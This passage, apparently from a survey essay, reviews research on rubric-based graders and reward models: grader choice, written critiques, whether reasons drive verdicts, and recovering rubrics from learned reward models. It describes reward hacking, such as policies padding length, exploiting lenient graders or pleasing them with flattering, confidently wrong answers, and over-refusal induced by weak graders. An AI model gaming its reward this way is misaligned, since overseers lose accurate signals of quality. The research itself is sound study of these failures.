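Mu and colleagues also trained a mid-sized policy under each grader. As the grader grew, safety stayed about constant and over-refusals fell. The style of hard refusals was good with the smallest graders, got worse in the middle and recovered with the largest. Their explanation is that a weak grader mostly rewards refusing, so the policy learns to refuse well but too often. With a better grader, the policy learns to refuse less but doesn't learn good style, and it learns both only with the largest. So the same written rules produced noticeably different policies, at least on refusals. The largest grader also did the automated scoring, which may favour the policy trained with it, though its high agreement with the researchers' labels makes that less of a worry.

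The grader's training matters as well as its size. Mu and colleagues chose a *helpful-only* model, meaning one fine-tuned on demonstrations of helpful conversation without safety data. They say they chose it because it had higher precision on disallowed content, so its flags were more often correct. A model with safety training may be quicker to flag text that merely mentions something dangerous, such as a reply that classifies a hateful sentence. The choice seems sensible, but it means that what counts as disallowed in practice depends partly on the conversations used to train the grader, and a reader can't see their influence in the criterion.

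### Newer graders

Those experiments date from 2024, and the smallest grader was too weak for practical use. Later work compares graders that developers might choose.

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy five times on medical prompts, with the same rubrics and grading instructions but a different grader each time. The untrained policy scored 0.257 on HealthBench. The trained ones scored between 0.296, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as grader, and 0.339, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Switching from the worst grader to the best therefore raised the score about as much as training with the worst grader did. On a graduate-level science test, the five trained policies scored between 0.345 and 0.406.

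The choice of grader also affected response length. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, 97 percent of responses reached a 4,000-character limit after training with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the grader, compared with 16 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 4 percent before training. A reader would have needed to know which grader applied the rubric to tell whether this reward favoured long answers.

Liu and colleagues used implicit aggregation, which gives the grader the most discretion. The confidence intervals for HealthBench come from resampling rather than repeated training runs, so some of the spread may be due to chance.

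In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two graders judged the same responses on about 8,000 criteria written by physicians. On the untrained model's responses, Doubao-lite marked as met 27.5 percent of the criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet. After training with a reward from the same model family as Doubao-lite, the figure was between 44 and 46 percent in three runs. Training appears to have pushed the policy towards responses that one grader accepts and the other doesn't, so a test of agreement done before training can be too optimistic.

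A third grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, was much stricter. It gave the untrained model 33.7, compared with 54.1 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the two ranked eleven models in nearly the same order. Uniform strictness should do little harm in training, because the trainer subtracts the group's average reward. Leniency towards only certain kinds of response is a bigger problem because it doesn't cancel out.

Strong models also disagree about what a text means. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro OpenAI's full document on how its models should behave, and had each judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1 percent, o3 35.5 percent and Gemini 36.5 percent. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

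One response was a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. o3 found nothing false in it, while Claude judged that the deliberate omissions violated the factual accuracy requirement. The researchers read such disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not oversights. None of the three models was consistently the strictest, so no fixed correction would make their judgments agree. However, the prompts deliberately posed difficult conflicts between values, and a long policy document leaves more to interpretation than a single criterion does.

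Some evidence points the other way. The QUBRIC experiments used rubrics that were as constitutive as the researchers could make them. Changing the grader changed how lenient the verdicts were, but training with a much smaller grader produced a policy of essentially the same quality.

### Checking the verdicts instead of the reasons

Defenders of rule-based rewards can accept most of this and still object that a person doesn't need to know how a grader decided that a response contains an apology, because anyone can read the response and check. Mu and colleagues ran all their labelled responses through the grader, looked at the mistakes on each criterion, rewrote the prompt and repeated the process. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) similarly compared candidate graders with expert verdicts on 940 criteria before comparing the policies trained with them.

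A learned reward model allows a weaker version of this check. A person can test whether it ranks the better of two responses first, but a wrong ranking doesn't show which consideration caused the error. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that anyone with the verdicts on two responses can work out which one wins, whereas knowing only the winner isn't enough to recover the verdicts.

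Lilian Weng, then head of safety systems at OpenAI, argued in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* that people also label badly when their instructions are vague, so developers narrow the instructions until they match the rules they would give a model. That is a good answer to anyone who prefers human labels, but it doesn't make the grader's judgement any easier to read.

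A raw percentage can still be misleading. If the smallest grader called nearly every response threatening, then only about 3 percent of the labelled responses contained a threat, and a grader that always answered "no" would score about 97 percent, as the two middle graders did. A useful check has to measure how many of the threats the grader caught, and it has to be repeated on fresh responses during training, because the policy's responses will drift away from the ones people labelled at the start. Both are easy to do when the question is whether a response contains a threat.

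Developers can check some criteria without the grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes deterministic checks, which use ordinary code to verify criteria wherever possible. Code could check a word limit, for example.

The reply is much weaker for broad criteria. Even the largest of the four graders matched the researchers' labels only 82.9 percent of the time on whether a response was complete and accurate, its worst result on any criterion. Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared graders with science experts on roughly 3,000 criteria, using a score out of 100 that weights "pass" and "fail" verdicts equally. GPT-4o mini scored 74.5, and four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, all scored between 79 and 82. The similar scores among the stronger models may reflect ambiguous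 criteria or disputed labels as much as weak graders.

Labels for broad criteria are judgements. *SpecEval* (2025) had three people judge whether each response complied with OpenAI's behaviour document, and they agreed with model judges at least as well as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the models' competence, but it also means that a check against one person's labels partly measures that person's taste.

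Some developers check their graders against other models. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) chose its training grader by comparing five candidates with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 responses. This is a reasonable way to pick a grader, but the three reference models are opaque too.

Developers can also rewrite a broad criterion as several narrow ones, as QUBRIC does. Someone then has to decide in advance what a good answer contains, and a response that gives a different correct explanation may fail. In QUBRIC, another language model mostly makes these decisions. Its reasons are as hidden as any grader's, but people can read the criteria, and a chemist who thinks one is wrong can object before training starts.

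## The case for reward models that write out their reasoning

In QUBRIC, a language model writes most of the criteria before training. A *generative reward model* does roughly the same thing at the time of judging, with the prompt and the responses as input. It writes a critique, then scores each response or names the better one. A *reasoning reward model* is a generative reward model that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length first. Advocates see these models as a middle way between a score with no explanation and a fixed list of rules, because they can judge a response to any prompt, as a learned reward model can, and they produce text that a person can read.

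Wang and colleagues say in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that writing a critique forces the model to identify what matters in the case at hand, for example that a program's logic matters more than its comments. Whether writing a critique forces the model to do this depends on how developers train it.

### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critique, score

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model with 27 billion parameters. Given a prompt and any number of responses, it writes principles suited to the prompt, uses them to critique the responses, and then scores each response from 1 to 10. A short program extracts the scores from the text.

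In the first of two training stages, an existing model judged each example three times. The researchers kept the judgements that scored the right response highest, dropped examples that the model got right every time, and fine-tuned on the rest. For some samples, they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint. They noticed that critiques written with the hint sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, as one would expect when the model already has the correct answer.

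The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 237,000 examples. For a comparison between responses, the reward for a judgement was

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response labelled best gets the highest score} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This formula does not include the principles or the critique, so a judgement with nonsensical reasons receives the same reward as one with excellent reasons if both rank the responses the same way.

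Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM on benchmarks that check whether a reward model picks the better response. It averaged 69.9 percent, compared with 68.6 for a conventional learned reward model of the same size and 67.8 for a model, trained on the same data, that compares two responses in writing and names the better one. A version that wasn't trained to write principles scored 67.5, so the principles seem to help. DeepSeek-GRM did worse than the conventional model on tasks with checkable answers, scoring 59.8 to its 66.7. The researchers suggest that a model that outputs only a score may pick up hidden features of correct reasoning that a generative model would have to work out in words. Generative models are also much slower, which matters when a training run needs millions of rewards.

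DeepSeek-GRM improves when it judges the same responses repeatedly and adds up the scores. With 32 judgements, its average benchmark score rose to 71.0. It reached 72.8 when a second model rated the 32 judgements and kept the best 16. That second model is a learned reward model that outputs only a number, so someone inspecting the strongest version can read all 32 critiques but has no written explanation of why 16 were discarded.

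### RM-R1: a rubric for each comparison

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a family of reasoning reward models that compare two responses. Each model first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning prompt, such as a mathematics problem, it solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its solution. For a chat prompt, it writes a rubric with percentage weights, justifies the weights, compares the responses and picks the better one.

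The researchers collected about 8,700 written judgements from stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told the stronger model which response was preferred and asked it to explain why, so every training example justifies a verdict the model was given. They then fine-tuned RM-R1 on these judgements and trained it by reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward as DeepSeek-GRM, plus 1 if the winner it named matched the label and minus 1 if it didn't.

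The strongest 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.5 percent on three benchmarks. The best conventional reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8, and GPT-4o averaged 77.7.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to name the winner directly, without reasoning, using the same base model and data as one of the 32-billion-parameter versions that reason. On RewardBench, a widely used test, it scored 90.9 percent, against 91.4 with reasoning. The gap was larger on RM-Bench (75.4 against 79.1) and RMB (65.9 against 73.0). Reasoning helps on some kinds of comparison, but where a model is almost as accurate without it, there is less reason to assume that the written reasons produced the verdict.

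### What a reader gains

The simplest argument for these models is that they can judge a wider range of tasks. Mu and colleagues needed 21 hand-written criteria for refusals alone and doubted that their approach would work for essays. RM-R1 writes its own rubric for each prompt.

The other argument is that an auditor can dispute specific claims in the written reasoning. One of Chen and colleagues' examples compares two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease: response A, a bare list of eleven symptoms, and response B, a longer explanation. A model trained by reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage preferred A because its list was comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 weighted accuracy at 40 percent, comprehensiveness at 30, clarity at 20 and helpfulness at 10, and preferred B. Its written reasoning included the claim that some of A's items, including vision loss,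 are not typical of the disease.

Chen and colleagues present this critique as a judgement based on content. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, so a doctor who read the critique could point out that RM-R1 had marked A down for a true statement. Scores alone, such as 0.7 for A and 1.9 for B, would not have revealed this mistake. This seems an advantage over a learned reward model that outputs only a score, perhaps especially when the critique is wrong.

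The example doesn't establish Chen and colleagues' further claim that RM-R1 faithfully follows its own rubric. The verdict is whatever letter the model writes at the end. No formula uses the 40 percent or any other weight to calculate it, so the weights can be sensible and have no effect. In Rule Based Rewards, by contrast, an inspector can change a weight and recalculate the reward.

### OpenRubrics: the rubric comes first

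In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a pair of models called Rubric-RM. The first writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the second uses that rubric to choose between two responses. RM-R1 reads both responses before writing its rubric, so it can pick criteria that suit a response it already prefers. Rubric-RM prevents this because its rubric writer never sees the responses.

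The training rubrics did not have this protection. A language model wrote them after seeing which response people or automatic labels had preferred. The researchers then asked the same model to judge the responses using the rubric. Where there were only two responses, they kept the rubric if the model chose the labelled winner. This filter removes rubrics that mislead the model, but not rubrics that the model ignores when it would have picked the winner anyway.

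Rubric-RM, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 70.1 percent across the benchmarks, compared with 61.7 percent for the best RM-R1 model of similar size. The untrained base model averaged 57.7 percent when told to write a rubric and then judge, so the instruction to write criteria was not enough without training.

A side comparison gives better evidence that a rubric can affect a verdict. The researchers ran a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with and without rubrics written by GPT-4.1 mini. The rubrics raised the judge's average score from 64.9 to 71.3 percent but lowered its score on ordinary chat comparisons from 89.6 to 79.6 percent.

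Later models have extended the idea. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the rubric writer and the judge in turn, and reports an average score of 74.8, compared with 70.1 for Rubric-RM. Its lead was smaller on writing tasks unlike its training data, at 63.2 to 60.3. *CDRRM* (2026) fine-tuned a rubric writer and a judge on only 3,000 examples each, and its 8-billion-parameter version averaged 87.0 on three benchmarks, compared with 83.5 for a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1. The two papers' averages cover different sets of benchmarks, so they can't be compared with each other.

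### Nothing in the reward depends on the reasons

RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM both learn from a reward that depends only on the final preference. This reward would improve the written reasoning if the model could reach the right preference only by reasoning well. If the model can often guess the preference from superficial features of the two responses, its written reasoning can become unreliable, because a bad explanation doesn't lower the reward.

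Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied this problem outside reward models. They trained small open language models, mainly the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on 40 puzzle-like tasks whose answers a program can check. The models wrote their reasoning and then an answer, and only the answer affected the reward. The researchers measured two properties of the reasoning before and after training.

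*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after its first $k$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after all $T$ tokens, and average the difference over every cutting point:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

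JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model ends with a probability of 0.95 for its answer. If it would have given 0.95 from the first token, CIR is zero and the reasoning had no effect on the answer. If the probability is 0.5 throughout the first half of the reasoning and 0.95 after that, each term in the first half is about 0.14 (with natural logarithms), so CIR is about 0.07.

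*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether an outsider could follow the reasoning to an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the text and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work it out twice, once from the question and the reasoning and once from the reasoning alone. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Reasoning can skip steps and still pass, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

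Training made the models more accurate but did not reliably improve their reasoning. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On matrix puzzles, for example, a model could become more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan, without working through the matrix.

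Yu and colleagues suspected that the models didn't need the reasoning on many of these tasks, and tested this by training a second set of models to answer immediately. These models did about as well as the ones that reasoned on tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned were more accurate by 0.18 on average.

### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to repair the reasoning on eight tasks where CIR and SR were close to zero. For one, they had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out solutions as if teaching a student, then fine-tuned the small model on the reasoning, without the final answers, before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on 64 examples raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to about 0.4 and the final SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 without fine-tuning to between 0.5 and 0.63 with larger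 sets of examples.

The other remedy needed no expert solutions. The researchers added CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer:

$$r_{\text{train}} = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r_{\text{train}} = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

With $\alpha$ or $\beta$ set to 1, rewarding one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question and scored the same reasoning again. *CRoS* (2026) similarly gives a bonus for reasoning that affects the answer, but only when the answer is correct.

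These were small models solving puzzles, which is a different task from judging which of two emails is better, but the parallel with reward models is close enough to take seriously. RM-R1's fine-tuning stage resembles the first remedy, which may make its reasoning matter more than that of a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. However, RM-R1's training judgements started from a known answer instead of working towards one as o3-mini's solutions did, and this difference could matter a lot.

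### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Two studies from February 2026 test reward models for the same problem. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure what they call *spurious correctness*, the share of a reward model's correct verdicts whose written explanations miss the actual reasons for preferring the winner. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled a reference explanation for each comparison and judged whether the reward model's explanation captured the reference's main points.

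Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a reasoning reward model, with Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, RRM-32B picked the preferred response 74.7 percent of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1 percent. But 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with the wrong reasons, against 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. They then used each model to train the same policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On tests of actual quality, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got markedly worse.

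Lai and colleagues conclude that spurious correctness directly drives such declines. A comparison between two reward models can't establish this, because the models also differ in size and training. But in this comparison, benchmark accuracy did not predict which model was safe to train against.

Their other experiment bears more directly on the training signal. They trained Qwen3-14B as a reward model twice, once rewarding any correct verdict and once rewarding a correct verdict only when the explanation also matched the reference. The table shows accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the rate of spurious correctness on three datasets.

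| Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

Training on the verdict alone made the model slightly more accurate but made its explanations worse. This doesn't always happen, since the explanations from an 8-billion-parameter version hardly changed. The improvement in the bottom row may also be partly stylistic. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations for both training and testing and judged the matches, so a model could score higher by learning to explain things as Gemini 3 Pro does. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 of any model tested, at 5.6 percent.

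Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared models' reasons with reasons that people wrote. They took expert comments from HelpSteer3, had GPT-5 split them into three to seven points per comparison, and asked 19 models to judge the same pairs and list their five main reasons. They scored each model on *rationale consistency*, the share of the human points that its reasons matched, with each reason allowed to match only one point. Even the best models matched about 40 percent. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower.

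One pair of responses contained advertisements that had to stay within 100 characters and promote a product called Tips. The experts preferred response B because A left out the product's name, used hashtags and ran over the limit, but they noted that B failed to mention playing in advance. o3 identified three of these four points. o3-mini also chose B, but for its emoji, its clearer separation of the options and its heading, which labeled the ads as under 100 characters. If the heading actually influenced o3-mini's choice, a policy trained with o3-mini as its reward model could earn reward by putting the same heading above an ad of any length.

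The researchers call this deceptive alignment, a term that usually refers to an AI system hiding its goals from its developers. Nothing in the ads example suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything, so "right for the wrong reasons" is a better description.

### Training the reasons directly

Wang and colleagues also changed the training signal. Their reward is zero if the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is correct, the reward is a score for the reasons, which is higher when the reasons that match the experts' come early in the list. A correct verdict with no matching reason also earns nothing. Rationale consistency rose from 25 to 37 percent, whereas it had fallen under training on the verdict alone. Accuracy was also 3 points higher on RM-Bench and 7 points higher on JudgeBench than with verdict-only training.

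The evaluation stops at five reasons because counting only the recovered points would let a model do well by listing every reason it can think of. *EnGRICH* (2026), which scores free-form critiques, instead uses an F1 score to penalize unmatched claims. The score is $2M/(a+h)$, where $M$ is the amount of matching, $a$ the number of claims in the critique and $h$ the number of human points. A critique that matches three of four human points scores 0.67 if it makes five claims and 0.38 if it makes twelve.

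*ConsistRM* (2026) does not need human-written reasons. It samples several critiques of the same case, measures how similar they are in meaning, and rewards the ones that agree most with the others. This should make critiques more stable, but not necessarily more accurate, since a model that always praises the longer answer for being "more thorough" would also produce very consistent critiques.

A more basic problem with training for reasons that match a reference is that a model could write the expected reasons and still decide by length, as in the French Revolution example. Better accuracy after such training suggests that the reasons shape the verdict to some extent, but doesn't prove it. The CIR reward has the right target because it favors text that changes the answer, and it would carry over to a model like RM-R1 with little change. One would cut the critique off at different points,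 make the model name a winner each time, and see how early the verdict is fixed.

A blunter test would be to replace a critique with one that argues the opposite and check whether the score changes. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek ran something close to this without intending to. One of their baselines, CLoud, writes a critique and then produces a score through a separate output layer. When they sampled eight critiques and averaged the scores, CLoud gained 0.3 points, while DeepSeek-GRM gained 2.7. They explain that CLoud's scores hardly varied "even though the critique has changed a lot". Perhaps the critique has little effect on the output layer's score, or the critiques may have differed in wording but agreed in substance. The averages aren't enough to tell which.

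### A standard that moves

Even if every critique were faithful, these models would still lack a fixed standard. Someone auditing Rule Based Rewards can read 21 criteria and know what the rule-based part of the reward considers on any refusal. RM-R1 might weight accuracy at 40 percent for a question about sickle-cell disease and at 10 percent for a request for a poem. Both choices may be sensible, but no document fixes either weight, so a developer who thinks accuracy deserves more has no written weight to edit. DeepSeek-GRM's standard can change even within a single reward, because each of the 32 judgements can start from different principles.

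Rubric-RM comes closest to fixing this. Its rubric depends only on the prompt, so developers can generate all the rubrics before training, store them, and let people read and correct a sample. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek suggest a similar split for their own model, mainly to save computation. They also suggest collecting the principles from cases where one language model loses to another, to make a readable list of the loser's weaknesses. An auditor could do the same for a reward model by gathering the principles behind thousands of its judgements and counting how often each appears. The list would describe what the model writes, but it would show what the model rewards only to the extent that its verdicts follow from that text.

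## The case that a learned reward model can be described in words

A reward model's written reasons may have little to do with its verdicts, so some researchers instead study ordinary reward models that output only a score. Anyone with access to such a model can have it score as many texts as they like, then search for a written rubric that predicts the scores. These researchers argue that if the predictions are good enough, people can read the rubric in place of the network.

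Describing a learned reward model in words would let developers read its criteria, as they can with a rubric, without giving up the data it learned from. A learned reward model draws on millions of human comparisons, while people who write a rubric by hand usually check it against a small set. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) try to combine the benefits of both for reward models at OpenAI.

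### How ARGO searches for a rubric

Their method is called ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. It starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt. For each pair, the reward model gives a probability that the first response is better. A grader reads the same pair together with a candidate rubric and gives its own probability. This grader reasons before it answers, and it stays fixed throughout the search. ARGO looks for the rubric $\rho$ that brings the two probabilities closest together on average:

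$$\min_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\rho)\big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and $q_\rho$ is the grader's probability under the rubric. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities match. Suppose $p$ is 0.8. The comparison then contributes 0.09 to the average if $q_\rho$ is 0.6, 0.19 if it is 0.5, and 0.83 if it is 0.2. If $p$ is 0.52 and $q_\rho$ is 0.48, the grader favours the other response, but the comparison contributes only 0.003. The search therefore concentrates on comparisons where the reward model strongly favours one response.

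Sodhi and colleagues run the search by using reinforcement learning to train a model that writes rubrics. In each round, the rubric writer produces a batch of candidates, each with its own criteria, descriptions and scoring scheme. The grader applies every candidate to a set of training comparisons, and each candidate's score measures how closely it agrees with the reward model. An update then makes the rubric writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones. Finally, the procedure reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the rubric writer's instructions to reflect what worked.

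### What the rubrics contained

The researchers applied ARGO to two reward models for chat, each trained on the preferences of a different group. Population A resembled ChatGPT's general users, and population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The table summarises one of the highest-scoring rubrics for each.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first | Relevance, then concrete deliverables | The exact answer with few extras |
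| Place of accuracy | Fourth of eight categories | Second of six |
| Favoured | A confident tone that accepts the user's premise | Direct answers, with one clarifying question if necessary |
| Penalised | Refusing to guess, abstract explanations | Invented specifics, menus of options |

The rubric for population A gave high weight to concrete deliverables such as code, lists and names, "even if minor inaccuracies". Sodhi and colleagues warn that a policy trained on this reward could learn to produce exactly what a user asked for, with errors that only a close reader would notice. They also see a risk of flattery, which OpenAI had already encountered in GPT-4o. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so the differences between the rubrics don't come only from differences between the people.

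ARGO also studies a reward model that compares web pages with the same content and different designs. The extracted rubric put most weight on content, layout and typography, and less on whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model scored a page with broken buttons higher because its layout was stronger. This is unsurprising, since the model was trained on raters' comparisons of the pages' looks, but the rubric made the omission easy to see. The researchers conclude that they need a separate signal for functionality.

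The rubrics for population B changed form during the search. In the first 200 steps, many contained gates, such as a rule that capped the overall score at 3 if a response invented a citation. Between steps 200 and 599, a typical rubric listed percentage weights, such as 30 for fulfilling the task and 20 for accuracy. After step 600, most of the gates and weights disappeared, and the grader used its own judgement to combine the criteria. Accuracy jumped at roughly the points where the form changed, and Sodhi and colleagues credit the simpler scoring with better generalisation. The result is mixed for anyone inspecting the reward model, because the rubrics that best predicted it also left the most to the grader's judgement. Similarly, Gunjal and colleagues found that their grader did better with a single overall rating than with a formula.

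### What 76 percent leaves out

On held-out comparisons from population A, rubrics fitted to the reward model's preferences reached about 76 percent accuracy by the end of training, while rubrics fitted directly to the users' choices reached about 64 percent. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths over noise in human choices and so gives the search a cleaner target.

They don't say whether they scored both kinds of rubric against the same labels, which affects what the gap means. If they used the reward model's preferences for both, the rubrics fitted to those preferences had an advantage. If they scored each kind against its own labels, the 64 percent may mostly show that people are harder to predict than a network.

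A grader using the rubric picks the response that the reward model scores higher in 76 percent of comparisons. Guessing would do so in 50 percent, so the rubric and grader together cover 26 of the 50 points between chance and perfect agreement. Some of those 26 points probably come from the grader alone, since Xie and colleagues' grader had most of its accuracy without a rubric. The post doesn't report how often the same grader agrees with the reward model without a rubric, which we would need to know to tell how much ARGO's rubric explains.

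The remaining 24 percent could matter little if most of the disagreements are near-ties, because accuracy gives a comparison at 0.52 the same weight as one at 0.98. It could matter more if the misses cluster around one kind of response. In the accident that Mu and colleagues describe, safety data made up only about 1 percent of the training data. If safety prompts were equally rare in a test set, a rubric that was wrong about all of them would lose only about one point of accuracy.

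Training is also likely to make the misses more common, because a policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, including some that would lose marks under the rubric. This happened with the two graders in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

### Principles from preference data

Other methods work directly from people's comparisons, without first fitting a reward model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) looks for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce the original choices. A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then judges the comparisons by each remaining principle, and the algorithm keeps the principles that help reproduce the original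 choices and apply to at least a tenth of the data.

Such a list is hard to test because a capable language model agrees with most people's choices anyway. On ordinary AlpacaEval comparisons, GPT-4o did about as well without the principles as with them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label and extracted a new list from 65 of the reversed comparisons. On 65 others, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 66 percent of the time with the list and 27 percent without it. With 324 comparisons for extraction and 324 for testing, it agreed 61 percent of the time with the list and 34 percent without it. This is good evidence that the principles carried information about the data. But GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so how well they predict the labels depends on which model uses them.

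They also used the method to look for biases, by testing suspicious principles on about 13,000 comparisons. The comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between chatbots, and PRISM, a dataset with a diverse set of annotators. A rule to select the "overly lengthy" response matched people's choices in about 57 percent of the cases where it applied, in both datasets. A rule to select numbered lists matched 62 percent in Chatbot Arena and 72 percent in PRISM, but applied to fewer comparisons.

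*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) finds the features first and names them afterwards. The researchers turn each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network also used to interpret the internals of reward models, expresses the difference using 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. A language model names each feature from examples, and the researchers drop names that don't fit held-out pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

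Across seven datasets, these features captured about two thirds of the improvement over chance that a conventional reward model achieved. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, and many of the refusals with the largest feature values were correct responses to toxic requests. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although 75 percent of the annotators identified as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those questions. A reward model trained on the votes might still learn to penalise an emphasis on sustainability where it is relevant.

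Across five datasets, 43 of the method's top 50 features significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI, which did not detect the votes for unsafe responses on LMArena. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so their method is better at finding preferences about style and values than at showing whether people reward accuracy.

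Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected explicit criteria along with people's preferences on contested prompts, and scores based on these criteria predicted out-of-sample human rankings. But people may misreport their reasons. Movva and colleagues checked their features against explanations that annotators had written, and 60 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33 percent for four random inactive features. The other 40 percent could have failed to match because features were missing, the explanations were very brief, or the annotators were wrong about why they chose.

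### Prediction and explanation

A rubric can predict a reward model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model works. ARGO tried to describe a single reward model with gated rubrics, percentage weights and, late in the process, looser rubrics, but the model presumably contains nothing like a gate or a table of weights. Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of principles may explain the same data equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. They add that their method can't show whether the annotators used any of the principles.

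The choice between equally good descriptions matters when the responses change. Suppose that in population A's data, responses with concrete deliverables also tend to sound confident. A rubric that rewards deliverables and one that rewards confidence would predict the reward model's scores about equally well. If the policy later learned to write confident answers without concrete deliverables, the two rubrics would score those answers differently, and an auditor who relied on the wrong one would misjudge how the reward model scores them.

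ARGO also scores each rubric as a whole, so a line that has no effect on the grader does not lower the score. The rubric for population B contains some very specific claims, such as that the reward model prefers refusals of fewer than 60 words. Deleting that line and measuring the change in agreement would show whether it affects the grader. Checking whether the claim is true of the reward model requires a different test, such as padding a 50-word refusal to 70 words without changing its substance and scoring it again.

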